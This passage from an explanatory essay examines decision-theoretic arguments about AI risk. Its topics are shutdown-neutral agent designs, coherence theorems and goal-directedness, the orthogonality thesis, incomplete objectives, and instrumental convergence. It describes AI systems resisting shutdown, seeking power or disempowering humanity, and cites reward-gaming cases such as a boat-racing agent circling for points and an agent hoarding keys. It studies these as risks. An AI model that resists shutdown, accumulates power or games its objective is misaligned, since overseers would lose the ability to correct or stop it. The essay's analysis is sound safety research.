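The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both. These grids are very simple, so the result shows that the method can work but not that it would work on a powerful general system.

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad objects that the design makes agents worse at their tasks. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short history or two in a long one. An agent that always chooses the long history collects two coins, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. Both have a usefulness of 1, because each collects every coin available at the length it chooses. If the long history offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and still have a usefulness of 1.

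Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent makes the best use of each possible length but ignores how its actions affect the length.

This "safety tax" is real, but the design depends on it, because an agent that would give up something to run longer has a motive to resist shutdown. The tax arises only when the agent can influence how long it runs, so it may be small for tasks with a fixed duration and large for tasks where continuing is valuable.

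Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the trade-off. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to stay on but still shut down on request. Thornley's proof assumes that an agent does not intrinsically care whether it has interfered with the button, but a system that respected people's wishes would.

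A shutdown request can also be evidence of danger. Suppose the request leads the agent in the example to think there is a 10% chance that continuing would cause a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91, so the agent prefers to shut down. Thorstad concludes that Thornley's result supports fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that the system would be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

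Thorstad is right that the result does not establish this. But a shutdown mechanism matters most if developers have failed to give a system good goals. A system that gave no weight to human welfare would not count the disaster as −1,000, so the request would give it no reason to stop. Thornley's design is meant to work even then, so accepting the safety tax is a way to protect against such failures. Whether the tax is worth accepting depends on how likely they are, and neither Thornley's proof nor Thorstad's criticism of it settles that.

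### Agents with absolute priorities

Other designs give some considerations absolute priority over the rest. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes that obeying a shutdown instruction should take priority over every other task. We can write an outcome's utility as a pair of numbers, with obedience first and task performance second. The agent compares the second numbers only if the first are equal, so it prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1,000,000). Decision theorists call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words this way.

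This design breaks the continuity axiom, since no amount of success at the task can make up for even the slightest increase in the risk of disobedience. Without some further rule, the agent could use all its resources to reduce that risk from one in a million to one in two million. It might then do little useful work, even though nobody could exploit it for a guaranteed loss.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) offers a way to avoid this problem. His agent also has duties that take priority, such as not killing, but it rounds the expected seriousness of a violation. A small enough risk rounds to zero, so the agent can drive to the supermarket. It then chooses between its remaining options by expected value.

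The rounding makes the agent violate Savage's sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, the agent is pointing a revolver at a person, and only one of the revolver's 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill that person but prevent many other deaths. If an empty chamber is next, firing would only frighten the person. The agent would not fire if it knew that the loaded chamber was next, because killing is forbidden, or if it knew that an empty chamber was next, because firing would achieve nothing. But when it does not know which is next, it rounds the 1% risk of killing to zero and fires for the chance of saving many lives.

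Barrington argues that training need not remove this pattern. Coherence arguments rest on the assumption that a system does worse by its own standards whenever it accepts a less valuable outcome, but a system with duties has other standards too. Developers could penalise it for taking a forbidden risk even when the outcome was good. They could also train a separate module to block forbidden acts, and the rest of the system would learn not to propose them. So whether breaking an axiom counts as a failure in training depends on what the developers reward.

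This answers the claim that every training process pushes systems towards maximising expected value, but the design has other problems. A system that still wants a forbidden result will look for loopholes in its duties. It could also divide a large risk into small ones. If it treated each 1% risk of killing as zero, it could take 100 independent risks of that size, which together give a 63% chance of at least one death. Barrington therefore suggests making the rounding stricter as risks accumulate, so his agent, like Thornley's, has to keep track of its past choices.

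## Whether maximising a utility function means having a goal

Bales and Thornley question whether capable AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers. Even if these systems do, the risk argument also requires that their utility functions express goals. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility does not imply having a goal, because any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function.

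### A robot that only twitches

Shah starts from any policy and builds a utility function to match. After each history *h*, an action *a* has the utility

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy selects *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can score more. Even a robot that only twitches at random perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else.

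The function needs an adjustment if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose its fourth twitch will tip it down the stairs and break it, for a total score of 4. If it skipped that twitch, it would lose one point but could twitch six more times, for a total of 9, so its actual behaviour would not maximise the function. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this, because skipping the twitch then scores only 3.

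This twitching robot is very different from one whose goal is to twitch as much as possible. A clever machine with that goal would have reason to protect its motors and power supply, and might be dangerous. This robot does nothing to prevent its own breakdown, and its utility function gives the highest score to a history in which it breaks down exactly when it actually does.

Redescribing the outcomes, which made the Allais choices consistent, can do the same for circular trades. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris. Arbital's pizza eater might likewise want a history that includes 33 rounds of swapping. Taken to its limit, this redescription treats every outcome as a whole history. If so, an agent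 never faces the same outcome twice, and its choices cannot contradict each other.

Shah sees von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the agent's preferences are transitive, one ranking of the ten covers them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and under the axioms ten numbers are enough to rank them. Shah also imagines a world without chance, where an AI system could predict everything. Most of the axioms would have nothing to apply to there, yet a powerful system would be no safer. The danger must therefore come from which outcomes a system ranks highly, and the theorem doesn't restrict this, because the ten numbers can take any values.

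Shah still thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems. He argues that this prediction depends on facts about the builders and their methods, which no theorem about rational choice can establish.

### Histories and states

Shah's construction defines utility over histories. It doesn't always work if utility depends only on the state of the world at a single time. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a version of Omohundro's taxi example, in which an agent pays $50 for each leg of a three-city trip that ends back in San Francisco. If the agent's utility depends only on where it is and how much money it has, and more money is better, the trip wasted $150, but an agent whose utility depends on the whole history may value the round trip itself.

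However, a utility function over states does not capture many ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment does not establish whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song. Playing only the last note, with a false memory of having played the rest, would not satisfy the musician, although the final state might look the same.

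Ngo doubts that either version gives a usable test of coherence for real behaviour. With utility over histories, an observer can always declare the actual history to be the best one. With utility over states, indifference between all states makes every choice acceptable. The observer also has to guess the agent's beliefs, and a strange enough prior can justify any limited series of actions. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, since the traveller who arrives back in San Francisco is a little older and has new memories.

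We could exclude these excuses by counting only the differences that people care about, assuming reasonable beliefs, and ruling out widespread indifference. But these are judgements about the agent that the axioms do not contain. Ngo prefers an informal, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness.

Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, suggested the less drastic repair of treating two histories as the same outcome if no process that shapes AI systems would distinguish between them. Nobody selects robots for one exact sequence of twitches, so that sequence would count as the same outcome as many others, and no utility function over these outcomes could single it out. This gives the claim some content, but only by assuming something about what developers and other selection processes favour.

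Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied to Shah that the theorems are meant to show that expected utility maximisation is the right model for agents we already assume to have goals. Kosoy thereby concedes Shah's main point, since the goals are an assumption. Kosoy instead expects goal-directed AI because defending the world against dangerous systems would take sophisticated long-term plans, and making such plans is goal-directed almost by definition.

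### When only the end counts

In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small theorem that shows when coherence does restrict behaviour. In their setup, an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has value. Some policies are then optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case the agent's choices make no difference to the value it gets.

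Suppose a robot is in one of three rooms in a row, and at each move it can stay or go to a neighbouring room. Let W, M and E be the values of ending in the west, middle and east rooms. Under an optimal policy, the robot must end its last move in a room worth at least as much as any other it could reach on that move.

| Policy | What its last move implies | Values that fit, apart from all equal |
|---|---|---|
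| Always go east if possible | M ≥ W, E ≥ M | W = 0, M = 1, E = 2 |
| Leave the east room, otherwise stay | W ≥ M, M ≥ W, M ≥ E | W = 1, M = 1, E = 0 |
| Always stay | W ≥ M, M ≥ W, M ≥ E, E ≥ M | None |

The robot that always stays picks west over middle when it starts in the west, and middle over west when it starts in the middle. Both choices are optimal only if W = M. Its choices between middle and east likewise require M = E, so all three values are equal. In general, a policy has no non-trivial values exactly when contradictions of this kind link all the final states.

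Earlier moves matter only because they affect which rooms the robot can still reach. Suppose the west, middle and east rooms have values of 0, 1 and 2. A robot in the west room with two moves left must go east at once, because if it waits, it can get no further than the middle room. With three moves left, it can waste one. The theorem therefore allows plenty of twitching, as long as the robot still ends in the highest-valued room it could have reached.

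The proof does not involve a swindler, so the objection that nobody will bother to money-pump an AI system does not apply to it. The result also holds approximately. If each of the staying robot's choices falls short of the best by at most 0.1, neighbouring rooms can differ in value by at most 0.1, and the two end rooms by at most 0.2.

The theorem assumes that the robot always knows which room it is in and where each move leads. Wentworth and Lorell think some randomness in the moves would be easy to add, but the proof fails if the robot can't tell which room it is in. They also had to assume that nothing before the end has value. If the robot earns a large enough reward for each move it spends at rest, always staying is optimal again.

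What counts as a state also matters. Suppose the robot has a light that comes on permanently the first time it moves. If the state includes the light, never moving is the best policy for a robot whose goal is to end with the light off.

So the theorem rules out some behaviour if a system cares mainly about how things turn out later. To support that condition, Yudkowsky argues that reinforcement learning usually scores later results, so it would remove a preference for going round in circles, even if some utility function over histories could justify the circles. This is a good empirical argument, but it depends on what training rewards, so it would not apply to a system trained in some other way.

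One commenter illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market run by a class of teenagers who want the share prices to show funny numbers and don't care about making fake money. The market would be full of easy profits that most of the class would ignore. Another commenter replied that those teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who did want profits. Competition can therefore favour agents that care about resources, even if it changes nobody's preferences.

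### A push towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but denies that this tells us what to expect. Coherence arguments can give us reason to expect some kinds of behaviour more than others without ruling any out. They also apply to an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, which may conflict even when an observer could invent a utility function that fits its actions.

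In one of Grace's examples, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant might have wanted that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wanted a good membership and low costs, and weighed them differently in each comparison, then the assistant, its developers and its user all have a reason to change how it weighs them.

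Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace then argues that removing such conflicts usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to want one particular sequence of trades. It would then waste less and so pursue roughly its old aims more effectively. An agent that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days faces no such internal pressure, because its preferences are consistent. Its owner might still object. If the owner would refuse to give 13 blue balls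 for a red one and the agent gives 15 on a Tuesday, the two could have done better together.

The gym example supports Grace's case better than the ball example does. An agent with no settled price between 10 and 15 could lose 5 blue balls by buying at 15 and selling at 10, but Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down would prevent this without fixing a price. So pressure to avoid waste does not always push an agent towards a complete ranking. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices.

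Ngo replied to Grace that we do not know what it means for a real agent to have coherent preferences. Grace needs preferences that are separate from behaviour, but she suggests that a preference might be a tendency to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but that does not make health points a good theory of health. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that a points system would still be valuable if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points. He thinks designing an AI system on the basis of utilities would be a similar mistake.

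Shah replied that Grace had assumed what he was questioning. He thinks the argument works if an agent already cares about fairly simple things, but he sees no proof that an intelligent system must care about anything. He was unsure whether GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, did.

Grace responded by distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it sometimes takes outcomes into account, and strong goals if it pursues them consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones. Shah agreed that this made sense, though he did not know how large the effect would be, and he identified the step from intelligence to weak goals as the one that still lacked support. Grace's later summary of the debate for AI Impacts concludes that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure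 towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness.

### What would make the claim informative

Describing an agent as if it maximised utility is informative only if the description could have turned out to be wrong. One way to ensure this is to require the utility function to be simpler than the behaviour it describes. If a robot twitches left or right at random 100 times, its utility function has to specify all 100 twitches, so it is as long as a list of them. The rules of chess and the goal of winning fit on a page and help predict thousands of a strong chess program's moves.

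Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. A robot that makes the same twitch forever doesn't qualify, because the shortest program for it just prints "twitch" repeatedly, and adding a model of the world and a utility function would only make the program longer. Like Solomonoff's prior, this definition depends on the choice of programming language, though only up to a constant.

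Fernandez also suggested that a system seems goal-directed when treating it as having goals is our best way of predicting it. Shah objected that this can reflect our ignorance. Many people find it easiest to treat a laptop as if it wanted things, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) express simplicity as a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by picking a policy at random. If the two methods are equally common and a classifier gives an 80% chance that a policy came from the first, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, so doing well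 requires looking further ahead.

They tested the idea on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did so less often and went to states with more exits. This fits the three-room example, in which always staying was the policy that no non-trivial values could explain.

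Testing a system in new situations is another way to give the claim content. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot can't be used to predict the next twitch, because nobody can write that part of the function until the twitch has happened. Levine suggests rewiring a thermostat so that it controls an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat runs the air conditioner and makes the room colder. A system that detected the rewiring and still kept the room warm would give much better evidence of having a goal.

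Evidence about a system's internal workings could also help show what goals it has, if any. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, because a system with a bad goal may find it useful to behave well.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a formal measure. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what the system does. Their score for a policy π and a utility function *U* is

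MEG(π, *U*) = max{π′} E[Σ (log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions, *d* is the option it takes, *s* is what it knows at the time, and *n* is the number of options. The expectation E is an average over how the agent really behaves. Each π′ is a prediction of that behaviour. For every level of expected utility the agent could achieve, the set of predictions includes the most random policy that achieves it, so a prediction assumes only that the agent reaches that level. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than a blind guess.

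In the main example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time, so the best prediction gives the mouse an 80% chance of doing so.

- Prediction from the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Blind guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the measure detects any reliable connection with the cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling every utility does not change the score, and no agent can score above 0 for something it cannot affect.

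MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell as they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. When they had a computer search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high despite the larger target, because the agent was heading for the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal explained this well.

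Shah's problem returns if we measure goals over an agent's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score, given a flexible enough set of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. But someone has to choose those variables, and an agent with a strong goal could score close to zero if nobody includes what it cares about. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take a low score to mean only that they found no evidence of a goal. Their measure also covers only the situations in which they observe the agent, and calculating it may be impractical in complex settings.

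Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One of their objections concerns a maze with no cheese, where every policy is equally good at getting cheese. Every mouse scores 0 there, which seems right, because the maze provides no evidence about whether a mouse has the goal of getting cheese.

Their more serious point is that behaviour may not show how detailed a description of the goal should be. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. If cheddar is the only food in the maze, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Putting different foods in the maze would separate them, but finer distinctions would always remain. A second mouse makes this harder, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese could be bluffing its rival or could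 have a poor sense of smell. Modelling what each mouse thinks about the other quickly becomes too much to compute.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This is compatible with MacDermott and colleagues' claims, and a well-fitting model can still be useful. However, a high score for one goal therefore does not show how the system would behave in situations where slightly different goals would require different actions.

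### Goals as predictions

The active predictor, Levine's alternative to the utility maximiser, has a goal distribution *g* over observations. It picks the policy with the lowest value of

Σ E[−log *g*(*x*)] − Σ I(*z*; *x*),

where both sums run over time. The first term is how surprising the agent's future observations *x* will be, on average, if we judge them by the goal distribution. The second is how much the agent expects each observation to reveal about the hidden state of the world, *z*.

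Suppose *g* gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. The surprise is then −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for warmth and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for cold. If a coat gives a 95% chance of warmth and going without gives 40%, the expected surprises are:

- Coat: 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.22
- No coat: 0.4 × 0.11 + 0.6 × 2.30 = 1.42

The agent puts on the coat, as an agent with utility log *g* would. The goal distribution has to be separate from the agent's real expectations, because an agent that only tried to make its own predictions come true could do so by sitting in a dark, quiet room where nothing happened.

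The second term matters when the agent can learn something. Suppose a sign shows which of two equally likely boxes contains some cheese. Reading it removes ln 2 = 0.69 of uncertainty, so the predictor will accept up to 0.69 of extra surprise to see the sign, even if it will never make another choice. A utility maximiser that cared only about the cheese would not sacrifice any utility to see the sign if it had no choices left to make.

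Goal distributions of this kind are also less flexible than utility functions over histories. The same *g* scores each observation separately, so the notes of a song get the same total in any order. This prevents an observer from explaining a robot's twitching as the goal of producing that exact series of twitches, but it also rules out a musician's goal of playing the notes in the right order. Adding a record of earlier notes to each observation would allow the musician's goal, but a similar record of earlier twitches would a allow the robot's goal too.

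## From expected utility to narrow goals and power seeking

Even if an AI system is goal-directed, the risk argument still has to show that its goal will probably be bad for people and that the system will seek power to achieve it.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom introduced the paperclip example in 2003. In it, a superintelligent machine has one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. It finds ways to turn almost any material into paperclips and eventually uses up the Earth, including the people who gave it the goal. It kills people because their bodies contain useful material and they might try to stop it, not because it hates them.

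The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name refers to orthogonal axes on a graph, which are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

Expected utility theory allows for such a machine because it separates beliefs from goals. Suppose a machine can predict the results of two plans perfectly.

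| Plan | Paperclips | Nearby town |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1 million | unharmed |
| Strip the town for metal | 10 million | destroyed |

Suppose a machine can make 1 million paperclips by running a factory or 10 million by stripping a town. If its utility is the number of paperclips in millions, the plans score 1 and 10, and it strips the town. If it also subtracts 100 for a destroyed town, they score 1 and −90, and it runs the factory. Both versions make the same predictions and satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory. Learning more about towns would help either version carry out its plan but would not change which plan it prefers.

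So a highly intelligent agent with a narrow goal is possible, but this doesn't make one likely. The axioms don't favour narrow goals over others, and a utility function chosen at random would almost never be narrow. If a utility function gives a weight to each of a thousand features of the world, a narrow goal needs a weight of exactly zero on nearly all of them, and almost no random set of weights meets that condition. But developers don't choose utility functions at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts as a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires.

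The argument therefore needs a further premise about where AI systems get their goals. This premise could be that developers will write down an objective that omits things people value, or that training will produce goals that nobody wrote down.

### An objective that leaves something out

Suppose someone has a budget of 10 to divide between *x* and *y*, and the true value of the result is √*x* + √*y*. An even split gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. A machine that maximises *x* alone spends the whole budget on *x*, because its objective gives *y* no weight, and the true value falls to √10 ≈ 3.16.

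Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general theorem of this kind. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the objective they give to a robot mentions only some of them. The theorem assumes that:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it mentions.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot cannot keep raising one without eventually lowering another.
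- The objective never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.
- For any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute are the typical reason for this.

Under these assumptions, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the boundedness assumption fails, there is at least one incomplete objective for which this outcome is not guaranteed.

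The harm from omitting an attribute depends on how far that attribute can fall. In the budget example, *y* cannot go below 0, so the person's utility is always at least 3.16. Suppose instead that utility is −*e*^(−*x*) − *e*^(−*y*), and that *y* measures the condition of a river and can become negative if the robot pollutes the river to produce more *x*. An even split of the budget gives a utility of about −0.01. If *y* can fall to −5, the robot raises *x* to 15 and utility drops to about −148. If *y* can fall to −10, utility drops to about −22,000.

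The damage may not show in early results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the others at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the others at 0.

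Real systems have exploited flawed objectives too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled, hitting the same ones, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

The theorem applies to broad goals as well as narrow ones. Optimising an objective that covers 999 of the 1,000 things people value can still cause unlimited harm if the missing one can fall far enough. The theorem also doesn't depend on expected utility, because the model contains no probabilities and the result holds for any process that keeps increasing the objective. But it describes what happens in the limit, when nobody intervenes, and gives no estimate of how far a real system could go before someone noticed the harm.

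### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put more weight on the other premise. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training instils goals nobody chose. If they are right, even a perfect written objective would not be enough.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give technical reasons to expect a gap between the objective and the trained system. They divide the system's shortfall into three parts:

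shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because a finite network cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Estimation error arises because developers train on a limited set of examples, and optimisation error because they stop training before finding the best version of the network. In practice all three errors are greater than zero, so a trained system almost never fully satisfies its objective.

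Limited training examples matter most for goals, because different goals can earn the same score on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value keys as well as open chests, and when the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. If every key in training opens a chest, an agent that wants keys scores as well as one that wants open chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as it could in a place with many of them, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest.

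When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, examples like these were few and open to interpretation, and there were no public cases of misaligned AI systems seeking power. In 2025, Maier and colleagues cited experiments that they thought showed early signs of a loss of control.

But a gap between the objective and the result need not be dangerous. Thorstad points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A catastrophe requires a much worse error, such as giving far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or valuing something else so much that it outweighs that loss. For example, suppose a system gains 1 unit of utility for every million paperclips and loses 1,000 if it disempowers humanity. It would prefer to disempower humanity if doing so yielded more than a billion extra paperclips. Capping the total utility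 from paperclips at 500 would prevent this.

Maier and colleagues reply with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. They argue that strong enough optimisation could turn a small gap into behaviour that works against the developers' intentions, and that nobody can tell in advance when this will happen. Their case that a gap exists is much stronger than their case that it will become catastrophic, which rests largely on the fact that nobody has shown that real gaps are the kind that stay harmless.

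### Values learned from human text

Heylighen objects that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. In living things, knowledge and values evolved together, because an animal's senses pick out what matters for its survival. A language model learns both from human text. It will complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people write. Asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and materials, and Heylighen puts the probability that it will suggest using human flesh at zero. On this view, a model without such values would run into the frame problem.

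Thorstad makes a similar point about an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to test more treatments. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, already far from the best model available, whether it would do this. It refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

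These observations about what is likely don't contradict the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. At most, they show that one way of training AI tends to produce human-like values. AlphaZero plays superb chess without such values. Heylighen also accepts that developers have to add guardrails to language models, because a user might ask for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note. If human text reliably gave a model good values, the model wouldn't need guardrails against such requests.

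A system can also know what people value without acting on it. A con artist, for example, has to understand what victims care about. Novels and court reports describe what murderers want as well as what everyone else wants, and a good predictor of text has to learn both. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could identify the plan people would condemn. The answer is weaker evidence about what it would do with the power to carry out either plan, since a system with bad aims would have reason to give the same answer. Heylighen concedes that nothing guarantees a model will always choose the morally better option, though he adds that the same is true of people.

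The objection refutes the idea that an advanced system would take an instruction literally because it did not understand what the person meant. It is weaker against the concern that a system could acquire goals nobody chose. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, and this training can reward other things. Some trained models seek reward, as the next section describes.

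### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies for incomplete objectives. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If it starts with *x* = 1, *y* = 5 and 4 units of the budget unspent, it can raise *x* to 5 without changing *y*, and the true value rises from 3.24 to 4.47. However, it is difficult to make a robot preserve things that its designers never thought to mention.

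The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the objective. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 9, a little more *x* is worth three times as much as a little more *y*, so the person tells the robot to raise *x*, then stops it when both reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updating helps as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also let the person change its objective.

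Russell's proposal is meant to give a machine a reason to accept such corrections. In his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, he suggests building machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence of them. Such a machine still maximises expected utility, but it assigns probabilities to what people want as well as to the state of the world.

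Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people would welcome it and −20 if they would not, while doing nothing is worth 0. The machine can act at once or let a person decide, and the person will block the plan if it is unwelcome.

| Chance that people would welcome the plan | Act at once | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 |

Letting the person decide is best in every row, so the machine has no reason to disable its off switch. But the advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the value of letting them decide in the bottom row falls to 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 9.4, and the machine does better by acting at once.

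A machine might reasonably overrule a fallible person if its confidence were justified. But someone has to choose its prior over what people might want and a model of how their behaviour reveals it. If the prior leaves out something that people value, the machine can become confident of the wrong answer, so the omission problem recurs in the prior. The proposal also assumes that developers can train a system to have this aim, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

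### Why different goals favour the same means

The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to explain why a bad goal would be dangerous even if it has nothing to do with people. Suppose an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. The left room leads to two possible outcomes and the right room to three. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we treat each of the six outcomes, counting shutdown, as equally likely to be the one it values most.

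| First move | Outcomes it leads to | Chance that it is the best move |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1/6 |
| Go left | 2 | 2/6 |
| Go right | 3 | 3/6 |

An agent with a random goal therefore has a five-in-six chance of preferring to stay on. It doesn't have to value survival for its own sake, because most of the things it might want are in the rooms.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutting down the best move, then swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the outcomes on the right, which makes going right best. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there is at least one that favours going right. Additional reward functions favour going right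 because the right room has other outcomes too.

In general, suppose the options after action A include a copy of the options after action B, once we relabel the states. Suppose also that the agent can reach each set of states only by taking the corresponding action. Then, whatever probabilities we give to the reward functions, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour A, the action with more options, as favour B.

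Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where R(*s*) is the reward in the current state, V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can get from there by acting optimally, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expectation is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the figure finite. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent stays for good in the outcome it picks, its power is 1/2 after shutdown, 2/3 in the left room and 3/4 in the right room.

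### From more options to disempowering people

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The theorem doesn't establish this, and Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out most of what the risk argument requires. Power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and an agent can pursue power without pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without wanting to obliterate every rival, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

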